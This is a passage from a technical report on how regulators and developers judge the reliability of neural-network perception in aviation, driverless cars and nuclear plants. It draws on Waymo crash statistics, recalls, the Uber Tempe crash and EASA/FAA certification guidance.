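The guarantee covers only the situations listed in the table. For situations between entries, the system rounds to the nearest one, so a reviewer still needs evidence that rounding never produces dangerous advice. Christensen and colleagues used simplified versions of the collision-avoidance system and estimate that one part of a full version could have more than a billion entries.

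The method does not transfer to cameras, because nobody can list every possible picture of a road and no table contains the right answer for each. The collision-avoidance network also takes its distances and speeds from other equipment. If that equipment reports an aircraft in the wrong place, the safety net will give the correct advice for the reported position, not the actual one.

### Letting the network decline

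A network that may decline doubtful inputs gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer answers overall. One way to identify doubtful inputs is to run two different networks and accept only the answers they agree on. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), the system outputs "Undecided" when the networks disagree. Conventional software has long used this method. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red when their results differed.

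Gottschalk and colleagues' results show what such a rule costs. They trained five networks separately on handwritten letters, each with an accuracy of about 91%, and counted how many were right on each letter. From those counts one can work out the effect of requiring different levels of agreement:

| Networks that must agree | Correct answers | Wrong answers, at most | Declined, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
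| 3 of 5 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| 5 of 5 | 85% | 4% | 11% |

(The wrong answers are upper limits because networks that are all wrong may name different letters, and the system would then decline.)

Requiring all five networks to agree rejects seven correct answers in every 100 letters that a simple majority would accept, and it still accepts up to four wrong ones. If the networks erred independently, all five would be wrong on about six letters in a million, but they were all wrong on 4%, roughly 7,000 times as often.

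The speech recogniser in the Vienna trial left a similar remainder, since it could reject commands and still got 2.8% of them wrong.

The remaining errors are made with confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the letters into eight equal groups by how confident a pair of networks was. For pairs with the same training data, the correlation between errors was practically 1 in the four most confident groups and about 0.45 in the least confident. Disagreement between the networks therefore exposes errors on low-confidence letters, but when one network gets a high-confidence letter wrong, the other nearly always does too. Some of these shared errors may be correct readings of mislabelled letters.

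No confidence threshold can remove these confident errors without also removing most of the correct answers. If a network errs on 1% of images and makes half of those errors with full confidence, it will still err on 0.5% of all images even if it abstains whenever it is unsure. Unfamiliar conditions make this worse, because a network's estimate of its own uncertainty is reliable only on inputs like its training data. Valentin and colleagues added their geometric check for this reason.

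Abstaining also carries a risk, which depends on when it happens. In Forsberg and colleagues' hazard table, a landing aid that reports nothing before the decision height causes a go-around, which counts as minor. Losing the lights and markings below that height is major, and losing them in the last 100 feet is hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A landing aid that avoided errors by abstaining in the last 100 feet of one approach in 1,000 would exceed that limit by several orders of magnitude.

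Developers should therefore report the error rate at several levels of coverage, using inputs from real operation and from conditions outside the training data. They should count confident errors separately. They must also report how often the system abstains, for how long, and what takes over in the meantime.

### People as the last check

Designers often count on a driver, pilot or controller to catch whatever the equipment misses, but in the readback studies and the Vienna trial, air traffic controllers left between 40% and 92% of errors uncorrected.

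A person who catches half of the errors halves the failure rate. Cutting it by a factor of 100 would take someone who caught 99%, far better than any of these results. The controllers were also busy with the task and met errors fairly often. Supervising a good automated car is harder, and it gets harder as the network improves because the supervisor has to step in less often. If the car needed help once in 10,000 hours, a person who drove 300 hours a year would have to step in about once in 33 years, with no practice and no warning.

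Time is short as well. In the three seconds that Pai allows a pilot to react, a car at 130 km/h covers 108 metres.

A designer also cannot calculate the combined miss rate by multiplying the human supervisor's miss rate by the monitor's, because both may miss the same errors. Errors that get past a monitor tend to be plausible, and a tired controller is most likely to accept a wrong altitude when it is plausible. In fog, a driver may be unable to see the pedestrian the camera missed.

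Evidence for human supervision should come from trials in which experimenters insert errors without warning, far enough apart for attention to drift, and record what share people catch and how long they take. Such trials are slow because supervisors would have to catch 30 errors in a row to support a claim that they miss no more than one in ten. With one error every ten hours, that takes 300 hours of supervision, and it would take far longer with errors as rare as those of a good automated car.

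## Checking the estimate against driving records

Road vehicles are the largest safety-related use of deep-learning perception, and some now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026. Its crash data show how often the car as a whole crashes, but not how often its networks misread an image. Calculations that start from errors per image should agree with that crash rate.

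### From a crash count to a rate per hour

Waymo's safety page reports crashes at several levels of severity. The highest level covers crashes in which anyone involved suffered an incapacitating injury or died. Waymo calculates that it had 55 fewer of these than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 94.8%. These figures imply about 58 crashes for human drivers and 3 for Waymo.

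Safety standards use hours, but Waymo publishes only miles. At 25 miles per hour, the speed that Kalra and Paddock assumed for their test fleet, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. The rate is then

3 ÷ (10.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

City traffic is probably slower than that. At 15 miles per hour the same distance would take 18 million hours, and the rate would fall to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷.

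Three crashes are too few for a precise estimate. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound when there are no failures, and with three failures the same reasoning replaces the 3 with about 7.75. At 95% confidence, the rate is therefore no higher than

7.75 ÷ (10.9 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The human benchmark is about seven times this upper bound, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. A bias in the counting could still account for some of it.

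The table converts three of Waymo's outcomes in the same way, at 25 miles per hour.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per hour | Human benchmark, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 0.21 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

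Waymo's "failure rate" varies by a factor of 60 between the first row and the last, so the figure means little unless the severity is also given. Counting every contact would raise the rate further. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported to the federal government, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile per hour.

### Choosing the human benchmark

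Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Waymo takes its own crash counts from these reports, so outsiders can check them. Its benchmark for human drivers uses police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's researchers described the method in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the fleet had covered 56.7 million miles.

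The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix, so using a single national average would overstate a fleet's safety in Phoenix and understate it in San Francisco.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its injury benchmark for human drivers to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct its benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

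### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026). Its researchers took the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted every crash that inflated an airbag and excluded those in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene.

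Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of them over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate for injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

The weakest step is the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. At the human rate, Waymo's fleet would have had about 203 reportable crashes. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed about 139 of Waymo's driverless crashes, which seems unlikely. They also held Waymo to a stricter standard than real drivers meet, since many people do not report crashes they should.

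The difference between the two studies is harder to explain in San Francisco, where IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes and Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, but the extra weight Waymo gives to busy districts may also contribute. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human rate, but the sample was small.

IIHS is independent of Waymo, but both studies depend on crashes that Waymo reported and miles that Waymo counted. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate for the 50 reportable crashes that involved Cruise or the 10 that involved Zoox. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all reporting companies. Its results are in the same direction as Waymo's, but they don't show how often the vehicles crash, because a fleet that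 crashed ten times as often in every category would have the same mix.

### Biases and objections

Analysts' first objection is that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Using human crashes from the same places removes part of this bias, but it does not adjust for the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night. Nor can it extend the result to other conditions, since Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall and the published comparison excludes freeways.

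Another objection is that the human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, as well as people in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study that accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk driving. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo.

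A robotaxi also has no driver to injure and sometimes travels empty, which must lower the injury figures somewhat. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that inflated an airbag fell by the same 82% as injury crashes.

The figures combine every version of the software. The fleet had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of its total comes from the first half of 2026. A new release could be much worse without changing the average for some time. If a release were as dangerous as a human driver, it would cause about two crashes with serious injuries in its first ten million miles, with a 12% chance of causing none. The problem would show up sooner in airbag crashes, since about 16 would be expected over that distance instead of Waymo's usual three.

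Remote workers may deserve some of the credit for Waymo's crash rate, because a car can request information from them when it meets a confusing situation. The rate therefore describes the cars and their remote staff together, and a company with fewer or less capable staff might not match it.

Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, rejects the claim that robotaxis are safer and argues that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes in any case. He is right that we still don't know whether robotaxis are safer when it comes to deaths. But his title now looks too strong for injuries on city streets, because an outside body has roughly reproduced a reduction of about 80%, and none of the biases above seems large enough to cancel it.

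### What the deaths can show

At least two people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind, fell into the road and died after another car struck him, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a Tucson newspaper article.

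NHTSA estimated the national death rate for 2024 at 1.2 per 100 million miles, and its early figures for 2025 were slightly lower. At the 2024 rate, one would expect

271.3 × 10⁶ × 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3.3 deaths

over Waymo's distance. Two is fewer than 3.3, but a fleet exactly as deadly as the average would have two or fewer deaths 36% of the time. With two deaths, the 95% upper bound is 6.3 ÷ 271.3 million, or 2.3 per 100 million miles. The true rate could be nearly twice the national average or about a tenth of it.

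Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need without a death. Two deaths raise the requirement to about 525 million miles, provided nobody else dies before then. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report deaths separately.

Another driver or rider started each of the two fatal crashes, but the national figure also includes deaths in which the surviving driver did nothing wrong. A fair comparison therefore includes such deaths in both figures or excludes them from both.

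The units also differ. The national figure counts deaths, while Waymo's method counts vehicles involved in crashes, so a collision between two cars counts twice. Waymo shows how much this can matter using national figures for all police-reported crashes in 2022, when there were 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles with the national crash rate would make an average fleet look 1.7 times as dangerous as it is. The estimate of 3.3 expected deaths is therefore somewhat unfair to Waymo, though correcting it would not make two deaths statistically convincing.

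### Crash rates beside ASIL D

At 25 miles per hour, the national death rate becomes

1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per mile × 25 miles per hour = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or one death in about 3.3 million hours. Americans probably average more than 25 miles per hour once freeways count, and at 40 the rate would be 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. The ASIL D limit for random hardware failures is 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 30 times lower than the first figure. Waymo's rate for serious injuries and deaths is also about 28 times the ASIL D limit.

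The ASIL D target covers only hardware faults in one function, such as braking, whether or not anyone is nearby. A crash rate covers every cause, including other people's mistakes, but counts only events that end in a collision. A crash rate above the target therefore does not mean that the human drivers or Waymo missed it.

Waymo's driving record is too short to confirm the hardware target. A function that failed exactly at the ASIL D limit would be expected to fail only 0.1 times in all 10.9 million hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming the limit from driving alone would take 300 million hours without a failure, or 7.5 billion miles at 25 miles per hour.

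### A pedestrian in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing.

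The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had set a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent needless braking, after which there was no time to stop. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

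A wrong label did not have to cause a death. Over 5.6 seconds, a sensor taking ten readings a second would have had 56 chances to track some kind of object moving into the lane. Uber's design lost the benefit of these repeated observations and disabled the second braking system, so the only remaining safeguard was a person with little to do.

### Recalls of driverless software

In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might not stop for floodwater on faster roads. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), an empty car came upon a flooded section of a 40 mph road in April and failed to stop completely. The cars could detect the water and slow down in such cases, so detection alone was not enough to make them stop. Regulators put the share of cars with the defect at 100%, as expected for a systematic failure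 in software that every car runs.

A month later, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that could drive into closed freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents, six of them in Phoenix. The Tucson newspaper found no Phoenix incident related to freeway construction in the federal data, presumably because the cars had not hit anything, and crash rates leave out such failures.

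AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) lists eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes another case, in which a Waymo tried to drive past police cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. California barred the company from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. Calculating a rate from these incidents would require knowing how many freeway miles the cars had driven.

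Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo issued two recalls in November, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One dealt with the closed lanes. The other followed a crash in May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled, but after passing traffic hid the officer, it moved off and collided with another vehicle. It had read the signal correctly but did not keep obeying it, and a test that scored the network on pictures of hand signals would have counted this as a success.

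A software repair does not always work. NHTSA is examining nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles that may pass school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Most of the violations came after the company said it had installed a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### False braking and missed obstacles in driver assistance

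Driver-assistance systems steer and brake, but a person has to supervise them. In 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden braking for no apparent reason, or about one complaint for every 1,200 cars. This ratio is a poor measure of how often the cars braked falsely, because one car may do it repeatedly and most owners never write to a regulator.

Missed obstacles have done more harm. NHTSA's investigation of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, completed in 2024, found 59 in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for an attentive driver to react. Neither Autopilot nor the driver supervising it avoided the obstacle. IIHS notes that the monotony of supervising such systems can make drivers less attentive. Later that year, NHTSA opened another investigation, of about 2.4 million Teslas, after four crashes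 in glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. Tesla's system relies mainly on cameras, and these conditions can impair all of them at once.

### From wrong images to crashes

Suppose that Waymo's networks processed ten images a second and got 1% of them wrong, or 360 an hour. In 10.9 million hours, they would have made about 3.9 billion errors. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes with any injury, from all causes, over that time, or one for every 21 million errors. The 1% is an assumption, but if the true error rate were a hundred times lower, there would still be more than 200,000 errors for each injury crash.

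As a forecast of injury crashes, Lohn's frame-rate calculation would therefore be wrong by a factor of about 20 million for such a network.

Crash counts alone cannot show how much each part of the system contributes to this reduction. Many errors presumably disappear in the next image. Others involve objects that the car was never going to hit, or that another sensor has detected, since Waymo's cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. In the motorway model of Oboril and colleagues, one in five severe misses ended in a serious collision, so most of the reduction must occur before a wrong image becomes a severe miss.

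Cautious driving makes the remaining failures less harmful. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car. Waymo says its car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting the child, an account federal investigators are still examining. No detector could have found the child much earlier, but the low speed left time to brake.

Other road users prevent some crashes by braking or steering away, and cause others. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions. IIHS's results suggest that the Waymo was usually the vehicle in front. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymos ran into other vehicles from behind at a rate 91% below the human rate, but were hit from behind at a rate 40% below it. Better perception would do little to prevent most of these crashes, unless the Waymo had braked for something that was not there.

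Other automated cars may not share this record. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system showed six of the 14 driving skills they examined and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. At 25 miles per hour, that is about one crash every 13 hours.

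## Deciding whether to accept the component

Waymo's crash rate could be compared with that of human drivers only after its cars were on the road. An authority deciding whether to approve a new aircraft system has no such record. It may have only a measured error rate of a few per cent and an argument about the system around the network. If the developer cannot show that the function meets its required rate, the authority can refuse the component, limit it to functions whose failure does little harm, or limit the conditions in which it operates. It can also accept evidence of careful development in place of a measured rate, or ask only that the component perform as well as a person.

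### Refusing it

Pilots' representatives come closest to outright refusal. The European Cockpit Association considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance, as quoted in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale trade-press article on Europe's proposed AI rules. The association means systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, a description that fits most deep networks. It accepts AI that helps people analyse information, as long as people make the decisions.

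Refusing the component makes most sense when a failure could be catastrophic and a proven alternative exists. For example, an airport with a reliable radio landing system has little reason to let airliners depend on a camera and a neural network. The case for refusing it is weaker when the alternative is an unaided person, who may make more errors. In the Vienna trial, controllers left more radar labels wrong or missing when they typed them by hand than when they used the recogniser.

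The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs in the EU, does not favour a general ban on AI. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) notes that some AI applications reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods cannot provide. A reviewer who refuses a component should therefore also estimate the risk of going without it.

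### Limiting it to less critical functions

According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, EASA will initially accept an application only if no learned component needs development assurance level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions. That leaves major and minor conditions, with limits of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ per flight hour. EASA thus avoids applying the one-in-a-billion target to networks and does not claim that they can meet it. Developers also cannot claim a lower level merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

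The FAA likewise wants to begin with advisory functions at level D and to gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It has no general rules for learned components yet, so it agrees with each applicant on what evidence will be sufficient and records the agreement in an "issue paper".

Collins Aerospace, an American equipment maker, obtained such an agreement for a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company described the network and its operating conditions, explained how it had collected the data and trained the network, and supplied test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues present the project as proof that existing procedures can accommodate machine learning. (Cofer works for Collins.) The project is a limited precedent for perception. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so testers can presumably use that algorithm's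 output as the correct answer, but no algorithm can supply the correct answer for every photograph of a runway.

The Swiss company Daedalean has been waiting longer than expected for approval of a perception network that searches camera images for other aircraft and for hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes, then alerts the pilot. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes the aeroplane version, PilotEye, as a backup to existing traffic-avoidance systems. AIN's *AI and Sensors Set Boost Situational Awareness* (2025) reports that Daedalean has also applied to EASA to install a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. Both versions are meant to meet level C.

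Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the company hoped for approval by early 2025. By June 2025, the regulators had completed two of their four audits and the expected date had moved to the end of the year, according to AIN's *Situational Intelligence Certifiable AI Empowering Pilots* (2025). According to EASA's AI programme manager, cited in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, an AI traffic-detection system, probably Daedalean's, could be certified early in 2026.

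It is unclear whether either regulator has approved it. EASA's September 2026 paper mentions no approval, but it lists guidance and research rather than products. Approval would show that a perception network can satisfy regulators as an aid to pilots who are also looking out of the window, but not that a network can replace those pilots.

Limiting the function has a weakness, because its classification may depend on people continuing to do their part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot alone overlooks 5% of conflicting aircraft and that a detector misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 0.5%. But if the pilot comes to trust the detector and overlooks 60% of aircraft, both miss

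0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

or 6%, which is worse than having no detector. EASA warns that people may trust AI systems too much or too little, and that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. A reviewer should therefore ask how pilots behave after months with the system, not only in a short trial.

### Limiting where it operates

A developer can also ask for approval in a narrow operational design domain. A landing network approved only for twenty named runways in daylight handles far fewer situations than one approved for any runway in any weather, and testers can photograph all twenty from every likely approach. EASA's proposed rules would require developers to define the domain and show that their data represent it.

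Someone or something then has to notice when the aircraft leaves those conditions. Suppose that this happens once in 1,000 flight hours and that the system fails to notice one time in 100. The network then operates outside its domain

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

times per hour. If it always fails there, this alone uses up the limit for a major failure condition.

Lohn adds that detecting unfamiliar inputs helps only if the system has a safe alternative. A driver-assistance system can hand control to the driver, but a driverless car has fewer options. Designers also cannot tell from detection how badly the network will perform on the input. Restricting the domain works best for a function that can stop, such as a landing aid when the aircraft is high above the runway, and less well for one that has to keep working.

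### Accepting evidence of careful development

Developers of conventional flight software provide evidence of careful work instead of a failure rate. EASA wants comparable evidence for neural networks and calls it learning assurance. Developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the component performs as required on new and disturbed inputs.

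Some of the usual evidence, such as test coverage, loses its value for neural networks. Coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, but every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and Daedalean, set out a process that addresses this problem. In simplified form, the developers:

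1. derive requirements for the network and its data from the requirements for the whole system;
2. collect and label separate data for training, validation and testing;
3. choose the performance measures and possible designs, then train networks and select one;
4. test the selected network on the unused data and record both its performance and the cases in which it fails;
5. transfer it to the aircraft's computer and check that it still performs as well;
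6. have the data and their use checked independently;
7. verify the complete system against its original requirements.

The fourth step connects model performance to the safety objectives by feeding its results into the safety assessment. Pai works in the other direction, deriving a testable limit on missed images from the permitted rate of missed warnings. Learning assurance therefore still requires a measured error rate, but not a billion hours of observed operation.

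EASA also asks for a bound on how much worse the network could perform on new inputs than it did in the test. With the inequality Pai uses, tightening the margin from 1.2 percentage points to 0.01 percentage points (one in 10,000) would raise the number of test images required from 26,393 to about 380 million. Such bounds are therefore useful mainly when the system can tolerate fairly frequent errors.

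Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, objects that EASA sets objectives without giving regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. Two companies could therefore offer very different evidence for the same objective. But if a regulator did prescribe methods, it might do so before anyone knows which ones work.

The joint industry standard from EUROCAE in Europe (ED-324) and SAE in the United States (ARP6983) is supposed to supply more detail. In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first edition in mid-2026. It was to cover only levels C and D, because the working group had not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA was worried that the standard would arrive too late for the agency's own rules.

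The FAA objected that the draft concentrated on the development process and not enough on the finished network. It wants evidence about six characteristics of the network:

- how closely its outputs match the reference data;
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions;
- its expected error in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how much small changes in the input alter the output;
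- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw note in *ML meets aerospace* that regulators lack the practical experience with AI that they had with conventional software when they set the rules for it. Without a service record, nobody knows how reliably good learning assurance produces good networks. But tests of the finished network cannot demonstrate very low failure rates, so regulators also need the evidence about development that learning assurance provides.

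NASA and the FAA have also supported a more flexible scheme with three "overarching properties". The developers must have specified the right behaviour, the system must behave as specified, and any part that the specification does not require must not cause unacceptable harm. The last property is especially hard to show for a network, because its parameters do not correspond to particular requirements.

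### The European proposals

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public would have three months to comment. According to AVweb, comments closed in March 2026, and as of 10 September EASA had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications individually, through special conditions based on its guidance.

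EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. Developers may retrain a network on the ground and install the new version through a controlled process. They must define measurable performance indicators and watch for deterioration in use. The evidence required depends on the system's authority and its effect on safety.

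The aviation blog 120magl says the proposal's exclusions include systems that could fail catastrophically. If that were the only limit on severity, the rules could allow level B components, which EASA now refuses, but a blog's summary is weak evidence for such a change.

On 3 June 2026, EASA also released a third version of its concept paper, the guidance it uses as a basis for early work with applicants. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules or knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also explores advanced automation, where the human user may be far away or absent. EASA invited comments until 12 August.

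The draft prepares for such systems but does not approve any. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems that cooperate with people or that people can override, and expects approvals in 2050 for those that people cannot override.

### Evidence from inside a landing network

Under EASA's guidance, developers should also monitor a network's "situation representation", meaning its internal description of what is happening. A network could find every runway in a test by recognising something irrelevant, such as the colours of a particular simulator. Its test score would then be a poor predictor of its performance in an aircraft.

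Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, looked for such shortcuts in a network that locates the four corners of a runway. The network divides each picture into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers found 512 recurring patterns in these numbers and could reproduce most of a patch's description by combining eight of them.

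The pictures came from two simulators and two collections of satellite images. The researchers classed a pattern as content, such as a runway edge or painted marking, if it appeared about equally often in all four sources, and as style, such as a colour palette, if it appeared mainly in one or two. They then calculated how much the network's final layer relied on each pattern. Content patterns accounted for 82% of the total.

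That result is encouraging, but the same measure hardly distinguished a better network from a worse one. A version trained from scratch scored 80%, although its average error in locating the corners was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the main network. The main network's median error was 1.9 pixels, and an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's calculated position off by hundreds of metres. Relying on the right features therefore did not make the network accurate enough in every picture.

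The researchers also built a monitor that rejects a picture if the network has not found enough of the patterns it relies on. The monitor needed only 34 of the 512 patterns. They tested it on pictures that contained the runway and on crops of the same pictures with all four corners of the runway outside the frame. Given one picture of each kind, the monitor would rank the one with the runway higher about 96% of the time.

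A missing runway is much easier to detect than a single corner that the network has put in the wrong place. The monitor would presumably also accept a parallel runway, because it has the same edges and markings. Valentin and colleagues warn that they would mistake a stylistic pattern, such as clear skies, for content if all four image sources shared it. They have not yet tested whether removing individual patterns changes the network's answers, and they studied only one task and one type of network.

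This gives a reviewer useful evidence against one kind of shortcut, but nobody can yet convert it into a rate of failures per hour.

### Standards for road vehicles and other equipment

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and AI in road vehicles. It supplements the existing road-vehicle standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Under it, developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, choose data and tests to match, and use the results to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. As in aviation, the required rate must come from the safety analysis of the whole vehicle.

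The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which covers equipment in general, has no method for accepting a perception network. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and recommends against it from SIL 2 upwards. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those for which developers can identify suitable additional properties and ways to achieve them, and those for which they cannot. The report imposes no requirements, but ISO and IEC have been working on a further document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide them.

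### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators already distrust protection systems that run identical software in several channels. In the United States, designers of a digital protection system must consider a software fault that disables every channel at once and show that the plant could withstand it. The same objection would apply to four channels running the same neural network, because a disturbance that caused an error in one would probably cause it in all four. A network is therefore unlikely to be accepted as the only protection, however low its measured error rate.

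In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint advice on AI that recommends considering how serious a failure would be together with how much the system can do without human approval. Most of the AI uses that plants have made public are far from the protection system. For example, Diablo Canyon in California introduced an AI system in 2024 to help staff search technical documents.

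A more ambitious but still cautious design would let a network request a shutdown but not block one. If the network missed a disturbance, the conventional system would still act, so the plant would be no less protected than before. However, the designers would have to limit needless shutdowns.

### Comparing it with a human operator

Safety-critical industries accept that people make mistakes. A developer may argue that a network should have to be as reliable as the person it replaces, not meet a limit that no person could.

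Nuclear risk assessments put numbers on those mistakes. SPAR-H, a method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2005, starts with a 1% chance that an operator will misdiagnose a situation and a 0.1% chance of an error in carrying out an action. Analysts then adjust these figures for the circumstances. If there is barely enough time, they multiply the chance of misdiagnosis by ten, and extreme stress multiplies it by five, which gives

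0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5

A network with a 1% error rate may compare less well with these figures than it seems to, because the operator's 1% applies to the diagnosis of a whole event, while the network's may apply to each image or each second of data. The comparison also depends on the network's role. Designers do not rely on operators for the fastest protective actions, because people are unreliable under pressure. A network that advised an operator might fairly have to match a human adviser, but one that replaced the automatic shutdown system would have to match that system.

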